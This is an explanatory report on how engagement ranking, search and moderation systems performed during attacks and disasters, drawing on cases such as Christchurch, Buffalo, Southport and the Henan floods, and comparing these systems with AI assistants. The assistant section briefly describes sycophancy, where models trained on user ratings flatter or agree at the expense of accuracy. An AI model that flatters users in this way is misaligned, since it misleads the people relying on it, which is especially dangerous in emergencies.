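# How engagement-optimized systems behaved in emergencies, and what carries over to AI assistants

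## How engagement ranking works and what an emergency changes

Engagement ranking orders content by the reactions a system predicts it will draw. Engagement means anything users do that the system can measure, such as clicking, liking, sharing, replying or watching. Facebook, YouTube, TikTok and X (Twitter until July 2023) all build their main feeds this way, and search engines use some of the same signals. On most days the feeds carry jokes, sport and family news. During terrorist attacks, wildfires, the US election crisis of 2020 and the COVID-19 pandemic, they also ranked warnings and rumours about events in which people were dying, and several companies temporarily changed their ranking rules. People now also ask urgent questions about such events to AI assistants, which are conversational systems such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok that answer in their own words.

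### From candidate posts to a sorted feed

X offers the best-documented example, because the company published much of its ranking code in March 2023 and has published more since. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, describe the 2023 version. When a user opens the For You feed, the system gathers about 1,500 candidate posts, roughly half of them from accounts the user follows. A simple statistical model thins this pool. A neural network then takes in several thousand details about the user, the author, the post and past reactions, and estimates how likely this particular user is to reply to each post, retweet it, like it, watch its video or react against it. The system multiplies each probability by a fixed weight, adds up the products, and sorts the posts by the total:

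score = (weight of a reply × probability of a reply) + (weight of a retweet × probability of a retweet) + …

The probabilities are forecasts that more data can improve, while the weights are the company's judgment of how much each reaction is worth. In 2023 Twitter set the weights at 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a retweet and 0.5 for a like, so a given probability of a reply counted 27 times as much as the same probability of a like. In the weights X published in August 2026, the reply weight was down to 5.0 and the other two were unchanged.

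In a hypothetical example of what the sum does, a wildfire is approaching a town, and either of two posts could appear at the top of a resident's feed: an evacuation notice from the county or a rumour that arsonists are blocking the main road.

| Post (invented) | Predicted reply | Predicted retweet | Predicted like | Score, 2023 weights | Score, reply weight 5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evacuation notice | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.057 | 0.04 |
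| Rumour | 0.004 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.164 | 0.13 |

Under the 2023 weights, the notice scores 0.027 for replies, 0.02 for retweets and 0.01 for likes. The rumour scores 0.054, 0.06 and 0.05, and ranks first with almost three times the notice's total. The lower reply weight reduces both totals but slightly increases the rumour's proportional lead, because most of that lead comes from retweets and likes. The rumour leads on all three reactions, so no set of positive weights could rank the notice first. Li and Gao found a related limit when they varied the weights in a simulation of X's ranking.

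Negative weights could move the notice above the rumour. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, a Russian-language account of the August release, lists a weight of −234 for the probability that the viewer will report the post. If the model predicted a report probability of 0.0004 for the rumour and zero for the notice, the rumour's score would drop from 0.13 to about 0.036 and the notice would rank higher. Some users concluded from the weight that one report cancels 468 likes. X's developers corrected them in a comment added to the code, which explains that the weights multiply predicted probabilities, not counts of what people have already done, and that a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like. But people report a rumour only if they suspect it is false, and early in an emergency few have grounds to suspect that.

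X applies further rules after it has scored a post. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's walk-through of the same release, X multiplies the score by 0.75 if the user does not follow the post's author. It also reduces the scores of repeated posts by one author. The first keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5 percent and the third about 44 percent. This is a sensible way to stop one author from filling a feed, but it would also lower the scores of a fire department's posts if it published an update every ten minutes during an emergency. For residents who don't already follow the department, both reductions would apply.

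These weights all change, but the general method of predicting, weighting, adding and sorting has lasted much longer than any of them. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* reported that in October 2026 Musk announced changes meant to make the feed rely less on likes, reposts and replies. By December the like weight was 0.708, according to *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread by Mick, a user who reads each release of the code.

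### Why engagement is a tolerable proxy on ordinary days

A company that runs a feed wants people to come back, see advertisements and feel that they spent their time well. None of these goals helps a program choose between two posts, because nobody can trace a user's loyalty next month back to that one choice. The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan makes this argument in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023). Engagement gives the system feedback on every post it shows, so it serves as a proxy, a measurable quantity that a system optimizes in place of what its designers or users want. Another Knight Institute essay adds a commercial reason, which is that session length, engagement and return visits measure the attention a company can sell to advertisers.

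Platforms choose different proxies and sometimes have to replace them. Facebook, in Narayanan's account for the Knight First Amendment Institute, combined likes, other reactions, reshares and comments, while YouTube ranked by expected watch time. Before 2012, YouTube had ranked videos by how often people clicked on them, but misleading and sexualized thumbnails spread across the site and the company changed the proxy. On ordinary days, a proxy tends to fail like this, drifting away from the goal over months while people complain and engineers have time to test something else.

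Even in ordinary times, engagement is only a loose proxy for what users want. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 US users in February 2023: the ten at the top of the ranked feed, and the ten most recent from accounts the user followed. They then asked the users about each tweet. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the ranked feed, but the users in this study did not prefer the political tweets that the ranking had picked. Such a proxy seems tolerable, because a poor choice wastes only a few seconds of scrolling and the next refresh brings something else.

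### What an emergency changes

In the first minutes after an explosion, most people posting about it don't know what happened, and those who do are busy. A ranking system can sort only the posts available to it, so if there are forty guesses and no confirmed report, a guess comes first. Search is even more vulnerable to this problem because the search term limits the results to one subject. The name of a street or suspect that nobody looked up yesterday may match only a few pages, all written in the past half hour. This is called a data void, a search topic on which little reliable material exists yet, so poor material ranks high. A feed may make the shortage worse. Nature Asia (2026) summarizes an experiment with nearly 5,000 X users in which the feed algorithm demoted traditional news outlets.

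In an emergency, facts can also go out of date within minutes. A road that was open at noon may be on fire at 12:20, and the weighted sum has no term for whether a post is still true. X does exclude posts older than 48 hours, according to Antipov, though *A Like Is Worth 0.5* found that the limit differs between sources of candidates. A 48-hour limit works for political gossip but is far too long for a moving fire. X also stores scored posts for three minutes and can reuse them when the user refreshes, but this delay matters little compared with the two-day limit.

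A correction comes after the rumour and may start out ranked below it. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues, 2026) models the feedback loop responsible. Items near the top of a list get more clicks because of their position, and those clicks make them more popular, which keeps them near the top. The researchers tested the model on hundreds of people using short lists of political news, a far simpler setting than X's feed and one without an emergency. But the loop doesn't depend on the news being political, so a rumour with a twenty-minute start could also benefit from it.

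False posts can also do more harm in an emergency. A false story about a film star does little beyond misleading people, but a false all-clear can send a family back into a burning street, and a crowd may turn up at the home of a wrongly named suspect. The ranking system gives a retweet the same weight in each case. Companies choose these weights for billions of ordinary posts, and a setting that works well on average can work very badly for the few posts on which someone's safety depends.

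Finally, fear and anger drive people to react. Milli and colleagues found that tweets in the ranked feed expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more anxiety (by 0.23) than tweets in the chronological feed. They studied people's everyday timelines, so applying the result to a disaster is an inference. It seems fairly safe, because people post more frightening things in an emergency and readers are already more afraid.

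Together, these changes can amount to a proxy breakdown, in which a proxy that normally tracks the goal stops tracking it. Reacting to a post no longer has much to do with being helped by it, and predicting reactions more accurately doesn't fix that. The forecasts may be excellent throughout. In the invented example, residents would retweet the rumour three times as often as the notice, and a better model would only predict this more exactly.

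Companies have responded with emergency overrides, which are temporary changes to a system's normal rules. Engineers can make these changes at any stage of the pipeline by removing certain candidates, changing the weights, multiplying the finished score by some factor, or hiding a post after ranking. X's code contains a label called FOR_EMERGENCY_USE_ONLY, which, as Antipov describes it, puts a post behind a warning and keeps it out of the home feed. The label's presence in the code doesn't show how often anyone has used it. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* also found a filter written for Brazil's 2026 elections, which removes some posts from recommendations. An election isn't an emergency, but the filter shows how a company can add a rule for one event to a general system. Someone still has to notice that the event has begun, decide which posts the rule covers, and switch it off afterwards.

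### How an AI assistant differs from a feed

OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026). Many of them will turn to ChatGPT when something frightening happens nearby, and its answers differ from a feed in ways that affect how everything above applies.

A feed shows many posts with names attached, often above replies in which people contradict one another, while an assistant writes a single answer. It draws on its training, which ended too early to cover a fire that started this morning, and on retrieval, the step in which it searches for documents to base its answer on. Data voids therefore affect assistants as well as search engines. If the search returns three bad pages, the assistant may combine them into one fluent paragraph, which gives the user fewer signs of how thin the material was.

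An exchange with an assistant is also private. A stranger can post a correction under a public rumour, and a journalist can see it spreading. A wrong answer from an assistant reaches one person, and usually nobody outside the company learns of it unless that person publishes it. Two neighbours who ask about the same road may get different answers and never find out. But an assistant has no retweet button, so its answer does not spread by itself.

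An assistant also doesn't normally sort possible answers by the likes they would draw. User approval may influence the model earlier, when a company trains it on people's ratings of its answers. This can encourage sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. A feed can respond to a wave of fear within minutes, whereas an assistant's behaviour in an emergency reflects approval that users gave weeks or months earlier, mostly in calm conversations. An override that works by changing ranking weights would have little effect on an assistant, apart from its search step.

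### Kinds of evidence and their weaknesses

Much of what people know about these systems in emergencies comes from incident records, such as news reports, official inquiries, and timelines of a single attack or flood. These records establish that something happened and often how. They over-represent spectacular failures because people rarely write about emergencies in which the feed worked well, and they cannot show what would have happened under a different ranking.

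Published and leaked company documents reveal rules and intentions that outsiders could not otherwise see, but they are incomplete. Narayanan pointed out in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* that the 2023 release lacked the trained models and the data behind them, and that Twitter stored the weights outside the code because it changed them so often. Gregor Wiedemann, in the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, judged a later release less transparent than it seemed because a learned model now controls the selection. Companies also tend to announce measures more readily than they publish the results.

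Measurements of deployed systems count what users saw or shared, but the cause is hard to establish. A post may do well because the system promoted it, or because people had chosen to follow accounts that write such posts. Researchers who study an override often use an interrupted time series, which compares what happened after a change with the trend projected from before it. In an emergency, the news, the audience and the company's other rules may all shift in the same week, and any of them can change the trend.

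Simulations let a researcher change one component and hold everything else constant, which is impossible on a real platform. But their results depend on how the simulated users behave, and nobody has good data on how real users behave in the first hour of a disaster. Trials that randomly assign people to different conditions identify causes best, but they mostly take place in quiet periods with volunteers who know they are in a study.

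In an audit, outsiders run a planned set of checks on a system and record its responses. Audits are the main public source of information on AI assistants because outsiders cannot otherwise observe the assistants' conversations. The auditors choose the questions, sometimes including ones they expect to cause trouble, so an audit's error rate doesn't measure how often the system makes errors in everyday use. The results also go out of date quickly, since a company can replace the model, or the search engine behind it, before the audit is published.

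## What platforms did during violent attacks

Much of what outsiders know about platforms during violent attacks comes from five cases. After the attacks in Las Vegas in 2017 and Southport in 2024, people spread false names for the killers. After the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, people spread a lie about a survivor. In the Christchurch attack in 2019 and the Buffalo attack in 2022, people copied the gunmen's livestreams. Ranking matters more in some cases than in others. A false name can spread because a search engine or feed puts it at the top, whereas many people searched for the attack videos or deliberately uploaded them again.

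### Las Vegas: a search for the wrong man

On the night of 1 October 2017, a gunman fired from the 32nd floor of a hotel into the crowd at a country music festival. The next day, Fortune (2017) reported at least 58 dead and more than 500 injured. Soon after the shooting, police announced that a woman who lived with the gunman was a person of interest. Users of 4chan, an anonymous forum, decided that her ex-husband was the killer. They found what appeared to be his Facebook page, saw that he had liked left-leaning pages, and built a story about an opponent of President Trump who had turned violent. Slate (2017), citing the BuzzFeed reporter Ryan Broderick, reported at least six threads about the ex-husband.

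Authorities named the real gunman on Monday morning. That same morning, Google searches for the wrongly accused man's name returned links to the 4chan forum under the heading "Top stories", according to Gizmodo's *Google's Top Stories Promoted Misinformation About the Las Vegas Shooting From 4Chan*. Fortune reported only that this went on "for a while". KQED found that the wrong name kept appearing in tweets for hours after police had identified the gunman, and that Facebook's official safety check page for the shooting displayed a post from a site called Alt-Right News.

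This is close to a pure data void, because a search for his name could return little except what strangers had posted since Sunday night. The results suggest that Google's system ranked pages highly for being new and matching the name, and gave too little weight to who had written them. *Fake news on Las Vegas shooter appears in Google's 'Top Stories'* (Nakashima, 2017) reports that both companies had removed the posts and acknowledged the errors by Monday. Google also promised to change the kinds of stories it selects, according to Business Insider. Only Google can know how many people saw the links, and that number matters because people had to search for the man's name to find them.

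### Parkland: a real news clip inside a false story

YouTube's engineers had built a "breaking news shelf" by the time a gunman attacked the school in Parkland on 14 February 2018. When the system detects a major event, the shelf shows established news outlets in part of the search results and homepage. Jennifer O'Connor, a YouTube executive, told the Washington Post that the shelf worked as designed that day. The Post's article, reprinted as The Independent's *New Zealand shooting*, is also the fullest account of what YouTube did after the Christchurch attack a year later.

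A week after the shooting, YouTube failed in a different part of the site, its Trending list, which displays videos that are rising in popularity. On 21 February the list included a video suggesting that a student survivor, David Hogg, was a "crisis actor", someone who poses as a victim. Vice's *The #1 Trending Video on YouTube Right Now* first reported it in second place, then added an update when it reached the top. A HuffPost reporter had publicly pointed out the video at 9:43 that morning. More than two hours later, around noon, YouTube announced that it had removed the video "as soon as we became aware of it". BuzzFeed News' *YouTube Blamed Its "System" For Letting A Conspiracy Video* compared that statement with the reporter's earlier warning. The video had more than 200,000 views by the time it was removed, according to South China Morning Post's *YouTube hoses down wild Florida shooting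 conspiracy theory*.

YouTube said its system had misclassified the video because it contained footage from an authoritative news source. Hogg had once appeared in a local news report about a quarrel with a lifeguard, and the uploader had reused the clip as evidence against him. The video made the list because it was popular, and the check that might have stopped it detected the news footage but not the uploader's claim.

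YouTube removed the video for harassment, according to the removal notice quoted in Mediaite's *YouTube Yanks Video Spreading Conspiracy About Florida Student Survivor*. A similar falsehood that didn't target a specific person might not have broken that rule. O'Connor later acknowledged that moderators were still learning to apply the harassment policy and had made mistakes. YouTube promised to improve its systems, and by the following spring it said it had also changed its recommendation algorithms.

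### Christchurch: the first day

On 15 March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed part of the attack on Facebook Live. Two Facebook executives published the timeline in *Update on New Zealand* (Sonderby, 2019) and *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack* (Rosen). The broadcast lasted 17 minutes and drew fewer than 200 views. The first user report arrived 12 minutes after it ended, 29 minutes after it began. Facebook removed the recording within minutes of a call from New Zealand police, by which time it had about 4,000 views. Neither post gives the time of that call.

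Facebook had two ways to catch the video early, and both failed. Its classifiers, which learn to recognize a type of content from examples, need many thousands of them, and there was little footage of massacres filmed from the killer's point of view. Such footage also resembles video game footage. Rosen argued that if the system flagged thousands of harmless game streams, reviewers could miss the real attack.

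Facebook sent user reports about live videos to the front of the queue, but prioritized reports about recently ended videos only when the user chose suicide as the reason. The people who reported the Christchurch recording chose other reasons, so their reports went through the slower procedure. Rosen said the company would reconsider which categories qualified for priority. Facebook also said that no one reported the video during the live broadcast. Business Insider noted that a journalist has disputed this, and Facebook holds the records that would settle the dispute.

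Before Facebook knew of the video, someone on the forum 8chan had posted a link to a copy. In the first 24 hours Facebook removed about 1.5 million copies, blocking more than 1.2 million during upload and taking down about 300,000 after users had posted them. Some later accounts misreport these figures. *The Buffalo Attack* (2022), a review by the UK communications regulator Ofcom, adds the 1.2 million to the 1.5 million, although Facebook's posts make clear that the 1.5 million is the total. Of the copies it found, Facebook therefore blocked about 80 percent before anyone could see them. That percentage leaves out copies Facebook never found, and neither post gives the number of people who watched the 300,000.

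### How fingerprint matching works, and where it broke down

Facebook could block so many copies because its software only had to recognize a file it had seen before, not work out whether each new video showed a massacre. The method is called hashing. Once someone has identified a video, software converts it into a short string of characters, called a hash, that can be used to identify copies. The platform computes a hash for each new upload and compares it with a stored list. If two hashes match, or are similar enough, the system blocks the upload or sends it to a reviewer. Platforms have long used hashing against pirated films and images of child sexual abuse.

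Matching can't begin until someone has found the video, so it doesn't help against a live broadcast. It also works less well on altered copies. People filmed their televisions, recorded their screens, added watermarks and cut the footage into pieces, some to evade detection and others to pass it on. Facebook found more than 800 visually distinct versions. For some, it switched to matching the soundtrack, which often stayed the same when the picture had changed too much to recognize.

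YouTube had the same trouble, and the public learned more about its effort because its chief product officer, Neal Mohan, gave interviews. At times users uploaded a new copy every second. Engineers hashed the original immediately, and the system could recognize simple changes, such as a video cut in half, but it missed animated versions and clips of two or three seconds. News organizations had also decided not to print the gunman's name. Mohan supported that decision, but it deprived YouTube's software of one of its best clues for finding related videos.

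YouTube then made two emergency changes. Normally its software flags suspicious videos and a human reviewer decides what to do. A few hours into the crisis, executives let the software delete flagged videos without waiting for a reviewer. Mohan acknowledged in KETR's *YouTube's Chief Product Officer On How The Company Responded To Mosque Shootings* (2019) that the company knew this would also remove legitimate news reports, and said their publishers could appeal. By the middle of Friday, California time, he was still dissatisfied and also disabled searches for recent uploads. 1News' *YouTube saw 'tens of thousands' of Christchurch attack videos uploaded* (2019) reported that YouTube had also terminated hundreds of accounts.

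Disabling that search makes sense in light of Las Vegas. Sorting by upload date usually helps people find the latest news, but that day it would have led them to copies that YouTube hadn't caught yet. Mohan said the news shelf worked and that basic searches pointed people to authoritative sources, but the Post's reporters found that for many hours people could easily find the attack video with terms as basic as "New Zealand". After about 24 hours, YouTube's managers felt that the problem was increasingly under control. By then they had changed several things at once, and the wave of uploads may have been subsiding anyway, so nobody can tell how much either override achieved. The main drawback of bypassing the reviewers is that videos get wrongly deleted, and Mohan gave no figure for how many were.

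Engagement ranking seems to have contributed less to this disaster than deliberate copying did. Rosen blamed coordinated uploaders, television channels that broadcast the footage, and ordinary people who shared it out of curiosity or to condemn it. Facebook had an obvious interest in that explanation. But the broadcast had fewer than 200 views, so ranking had hardly promoted it, and the many homemade versions fit his account.

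### Buffalo and the shared protocol

After Christchurch, the governments of New Zealand and France launched the Christchurch Call, a set of commitments by states and technology companies to act against terrorist content online. One commitment is to respond quickly and jointly when an attacker streams an attack. The industry's main tool for this is the Content Incident Protocol, an emergency procedure for videos made by attackers or their accomplices. It was devised by members of the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded in 2017. GIFCT became an independent organization after Christchurch.

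GIFCT's *Incident Response* (2022) sets out four conditions for using the Content Incident Protocol. There must be an ongoing terrorist or mass violence event, a livestream or recording by the perpetrator or an accomplice, footage of murder or attempted murder, and a copy on a member's platform or so widely available that it will inevitably reach one. GIFCT's *Content Incident Protocol* assigns the decision to the forum's Operating Board, which in 2022 consisted of the four founding companies. GIFCT then alerts its members and the affected governments, and members add hashes of the footage to a shared database. They don't share the original files or any user data, and each company applies its own rules to whatever it finds. Sharing hashes saves each company from having to discover the same video itself, but one mistaken hash can lead several platforms to remove an innocent video, a risk Ofcom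 raised in its review.

The protocol's hardest test came on 14 May 2022, when a gunman killed ten people at a supermarket in a mostly Black neighbourhood of Buffalo, New York. He had studied the Christchurch attack and copied its methods, including the helmet camera. He chose to livestream on Twitch, which Amazon owns, partly because people could watch without an account.

| | Christchurch, 2019 (Facebook Live) | Buffalo, 2022 (Twitch) |
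|---|---|---|
| Length of broadcast | 17 minutes | Just under 25 minutes, mostly before the shooting |
| Live audience | Fewer than 200 views | 28 viewers or fewer |
| How it ended | The broadcast ended before Facebook acted | Twitch cut it off less than two minutes after the first shots |
| Distinct versions hashed | More than 800 videos, by Facebook | About 130 videos and 740 images, by GIFCT members in just over a day |

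The gap between Twitch's and Facebook's response times was probably wider than an Associated Press article in Fortune (2022) suggested. The article compared Twitch's two minutes with 17 minutes for Facebook in 2019, but 17 minutes was the length of the Christchurch broadcast. The recording was still up when a user first reported it, 29 minutes after the broadcast began.

Twitch has declined to explain how it acted so quickly, saying that attackers could exploit the answer. Megan Squire of the Southern Poverty Law Center, which monitors US hate groups, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2022) that a viewer had probably flagged the stream. If she is right, the difference between two minutes and half an hour depended partly on whether one of a few dozen viewers reported what they saw.

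The fast removal did little to contain the video. The shooting began at 2:30 p.m., according to the Anti-Defamation League, a US organization that tracks extremism, and GIFCT activated the protocol two hours and 22 minutes later. By then someone had saved the stream, and a copy reached Streamable, a small video site outside GIFCT. The copy drew more than three million views before Streamable took it down on Sunday afternoon, according to *Only 22 saw the Buffalo shooting live. Millions have seen it since* (2022), a Washington Post report carried by Stars and Stripes. When the Post alerted Streamable early that day, it received an automatic reply saying that the site's staff worked Monday to Friday.

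Much of that audience came from larger sites. One Facebook post linking to the Streamable copy received 46,000 shares and stayed up for more than ten hours. Facebook told some users who reported the link that it didn't violate its rules, though Meta, Facebook's owner, later said it did. Facebook's matching system would probably have blocked the video itself if someone had uploaded it, but a link has no footage to match, and GIFCT had not yet carried out its plan, announced the year before, to share web addresses as well. Meta then blocked links to the video. Engagement may have mattered more here than in Christchurch, since feeds promote widely shared posts, but the Post had no data on how many people saw the Facebook post through ranking.

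ADL's *Footage of Buffalo Attack Spread Quickly Across Platforms* reports that researchers could still find the footage on Facebook, Twitter, Instagram and Reddit five days after the attack. Squire thought the platforms had done "pretty well". Hany Farid, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thought they had repeated the failure of 2019. He advises the Counter Extremism Project, the campaign group that published *Tech Companies Fail To Stop Buffalo Attack Video From Proliferating Online*. Both views are defensible, because the original stream reached almost no one, but a single copy on one small site reached more than 100,000 times as many people.

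Four months after the Buffalo attack, a gunman in Memphis, Tennessee, streamed part of a series of shootings on Facebook Live. GIFCT activated the same protocol, but the footage spread much less than the Buffalo video. Ofcom compared the two cases and concluded that industry responses had apparently played very little role in the difference, and that a small group of ideological supporters had kept the Buffalo video circulating. The comparison is a good reason not to automatically credit the protocol when a video fails to spread, though two attacks can't establish a rule, especially when the evidence on Memphis came from a single organization's analysis.

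### How often companies have used the protocol

GIFCT's *Incident Response Activity* lists 56 activations of its wider emergency framework between Christchurch, for which it records a prototype, and 2 October 2026. Ten used the Content Incident Protocol, and two used a related procedure for photographs, audio or text made by an attacker. In 2025 GIFCT replaced both with the Perpetrator Content Incident, which it has declared eight times. Only these 20 activations opened the shared database to hashes from a particular attack. The other 36 were at lower levels, which mostly serve to keep companies informed.

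Activations of GIFCT's framework rose from three by the end of 2020 to 21 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. GIFCT widened the framework over the years and added new kinds of alert, so the increase doesn't mean that attackers stream seven times as often. GIFCT revised the framework partly out of concern about AI-generated content around attacks, according to its summary of the review.

The list also gives some idea of how unusual the famous cases are. By June 2022, GIFCT had contacted its members about more than 270 violent events in 41 countries, and it had activated the full protocol for only three of them since Christchurch. Journalists wrote about Buffalo because the video spread, while a company that removes a stream before anyone copies it may prefer not to disclose that an attacker used its service. The five cases can therefore explain how particular safeguards fail, but no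 one can calculate a failure rate from them. GIFCT's own figures don't provide one either because, as it acknowledged after Buffalo, a count of hashed items measures how many versions people made, not how many people watched them.

### Southport: a false name and a riot

On 29 July 2024 a 17-year-old killed three girls in Southport, a seaside town in north-west England. The dangerous material in this case was a written claim that the killer was a Muslim asylum seeker called "Ali Al-Shakati", and every part of it was false. A fingerprint database can't stop a sentence that anyone can retype. GIFCT's list has no entry for Southport or for the 2021 attack on the US Capitol.

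*Social media, misinformation and harmful algorithms* (2025), a report by the British parliament's Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, includes a timeline of the Southport attack that starts at 11:47 and first lists social media activity at 13:49. The next day, police said that the name circulating online for the suspect was wrong. They could not publish his real name because he was under 18, and rules protecting his trial limited what else they could release. Another parliamentary committee concluded that this lack of information had allowed misinformation to grow. Over the following days, crowds attacked a mosque in Southport, threw bricks at police and, in other towns, tried to burn buildings that housed asylum seekers.

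Ofcom investigated that autumn and found that accounts with more than 100,000 followers had spread the false identification. It concluded that social media posts appeared to have contributed to the disorder. It is less clear how much of that spread was due to ranking, and the two main inquiries of 2025 approached the question differently.

Amnesty International's *UK* (2025), a technical study of X's published code, found that the system gives top priority to posts likely to start a "conversation", whether or not they are true or hateful. Amnesty International UK added that it also boosts accounts that pay for a subscription. The heavy weight that Twitter gave replies in 2023 fits this description. Amnesty concluded that X's design had played a central role in spreading the false stories. The code supports the narrower conclusion that X had built a system likely to promote them. It can't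 show how many people saw the false name because of the algorithm.

Amnesty also pointed to Tommy Robinson, a far-right activist whose account X had restored after an earlier ban. His posts received over 580 million views in the two weeks after the attack, according to Scottish Legal News' *Elon Musk's X fuelled racist riots in England and Northern Ireland*. The figure gives some sense of the reach one restored account can have, but it is a poor measure of amplification because it covers everything he posted and includes views by his own followers. Amnesty wrote to X on 18 July 2025, and X had not replied when the study came out on 6 August, according to Dawn (2025).

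The parliamentary committee took evidence from experts, regulators and the companies. Its summary states that recommendation algorithms had amplified misleading and hateful messages, but the body of the report is more cautious, saying that calls to violence were "in some cases seemingly amplified". The committee also asked for more research into how far these algorithms spread harm. It was more certain that the companies' business models reward dangerous content and had endangered public safety after the murders, a finding quoted in *Social media, misinformation, and harmful algorithms*, a summary by the law firm Wiggin.

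Google, Meta, TikTok and X all sent representatives, who accepted that they should answer to Parliament. Particle.news' *Commons Committee Finds Online Safety Act Fails to Curb Misinformation* reports that X, Meta and TikTok said they would have responded to the crisis in the same way even if Britain's new Online Safety Act had been fully in force. They may have meant that they had already done what the Act would require. The committee was more critical of the Act, finding little evidence that the full version would have made any difference.

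The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee recommended that platforms demote misinformation once fact-checkers have identified it, and that they prepare stricter measures for crises. It published replies from the government and Ofcom in October 2025. *Online safety, generative AI and misinformation* (2026), by the law firm Lewis Silkin, reported that by May 2026 MPs were renewing their demands and the government was resisting them. In Southport, demotion after a fact-check would have come late, because the false name was circulating within hours and police did not reject it until the next day. To act on the first evening, a platform would have had to slow the claim's spread without knowing whether it was true.

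## What platforms did during natural disasters

In a flood or an earthquake, people use social media to ask for a boat, check whether a road is open, and pass on official warnings. Platforms have failed these people by promoting false content, burying urgent requests under more popular posts, and blocking official warnings. A measure that addresses one of these failures may not help with the other two.

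### Henan: requests for rescue that few people saw

In July 2021, up to 20 centimetres of rain fell in one hour in Henan, a province in central China. The floods killed at least 302 people. Residents asked for help on Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter, using the phrase "Henan Rainstorm Mutual Aid". *Help! Can You Hear Me?* (He, Deng and colleagues, 2022) is a study of 141,674 posts that contained the phrase. The researchers sorted 1,000 by hand and used them to train a classifier, which labelled the rest with about 80 percent accuracy.

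About 39 percent of the posts asked for help, and a larger share expressed opinions or good wishes. Requests for help drew fewer likes and comments on average than any other type of post. Among these requests, 2.5 percent received 97.5 percent of the likes and comments, and 41.8 percent received no reaction.

Popularity ranking can bury requests for help even when everyone means well. Suppose a family on a roof needs a boat, and five of the 10,000 people who might see their post have one nearby. Most of the others can't help and scroll past, so the post gets few reactions and the system shows it to fewer people, which makes it less likely to reach any of the five. Anyone can like a post that says "Stay safe, Henan", and a ranking formula that adds up reactions counts a like from a rescue crew the same as one from a stranger 1,000 kilometres away. Weibo gave posts with more likes, comments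 and shares a higher popularity score, and its default view of a topic favoured posts that someone had just liked or shared. Users wrote "up!" under neglected requests to keep them visible.

We can't conclude from these figures that four families in ten went unheard, because only 4,702 of the roughly 55,500 requests were original posts. The rest were reposts, which often get no reaction of their own. Many successful requests were probably missing too, because people had agreed to delete their requests once rescuers reached them, and He and colleagues collected the data in late September. They found that accounts with more followers got far more attention, but that would happen to some extent under any ranking, and they didn't compare Weibo's ranking with another one.

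Reactions to a post are a poor measure of whether people were rescued. One Weibo request on behalf of a village of 8,000 people was still up after troops had arrived, and other users asked the author to delete it. Another, for 11 people including a woman who had collapsed, had no phone number. Commenters asked for one, the author supplied it, and a volunteer replied that the rescue team had the details. Without Weibo, that request might not have reached the team.

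Users provided the main remedies by circulating a template for requests and telling people to include a phone number. After adjusting for other features of the post and its author, He and colleagues found that original requests with a phone number drew 31 percent more reactions, those with pictures or video 39 percent more, and those using the template 6 percent more. These are correlations, and a family able to film its street may differ in other ways from one with a dying phone. Such techniques also can't move every request to the top. The researchers proposed a recommendation system that prioritizes requests few people have noticed, but did not test one.

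### Safety Check: a separate channel with a faulty trigger

Facebook's Safety Check, introduced in 2014, asks users in an affected area whether they are safe and lets them inform their friends with one tap. It doesn't rely on the feed's ranking to reach the right people. At first Facebook's staff decided when to activate it. During 2016 the company switched to activating it automatically when both an outside crisis-monitoring firm had reported an incident and enough people nearby were posting about it.

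The best-known errors of Facebook's Safety Check in 2016 involved an attack and a protest. In March, after a bombing in a park in Lahore, Pakistan, Facebook asked people on other continents whether they were safe, then apologized and blamed a bug. In December, it activated Safety Check for an "explosion" in Bangkok, where a protester had thrown firecrackers at a government building. The alert page linked to an article that reused footage of a 2015 bombing.

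The Lahore error sent a real alert to the wrong people, which better location data could prevent. The Bangkok error is harder to prevent because people post about a loud bang whether or not anyone is hurt. A count of local posts can therefore show that something has alarmed the neighbourhood, but not that it is dangerous.

### Noto: false pleas and payment for views

A magnitude 7.6 earthquake struck Japan's Noto Peninsula on 1 January 2024. A government research institute used software to analyse a tenth of all Japanese-language posts on X. In the first 24 hours it found 1,091 reports of people needing rescue and classified 104 of them as false, according to the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *2024 White Paper on Information and Communications in Japan* (2024). If the sample was typical, X carried about 1,000 false rescue reports that day. After the 2016 Kumamoto earthquake,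 the equivalent figure was 1 out of 573 reports. These figures are estimates, because the software identifies false reports by signs such as addresses that don't exist.

Some false pleas for help diverted rescuers after the 2024 Noto Peninsula earthquake in Japan. The Japan Times (2024) reported that in July police arrested a 25-year-old man from Saitama, near Tokyo, who had posed as a victim about three hours after the earthquake. He admitted it and said he had wanted a lot of responses. Officers had gone to help and found no damage. Local organizations interviewed for the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Survey Results on Digital Utilization Trends in the 2024 Noto Peninsula Earthquake* (2025) also described rescue teams that went out on false reports and found nobody. The ministry surveyed 1,092 people who had been in the region, and about 5 percent of residents and 32.6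 percent of people staying there temporarily said that doubtful information had caused them harm or inconvenience. None of this establishes that a real victim waited longer because of a false plea, although that is the obvious danger.

Many other accounts copied other people's pleas and news. For *令和６年能登半島地震におけるデジタル空間の偽誤情報流通状況の報告*, a preliminary report to the ministry, Shibuya and Nakazato (2024) searched 2.3 million posts from the first three days and found 3,938 copies of 54 texts. One text accounted for 1,742 of the copies. The researchers guessed each user's language from the profile and estimated that 91.9 percent of the copies came from people who didn't normally use Japanese. The figure was about 85 percent in a later presentation published by Miyagi Prefecture.

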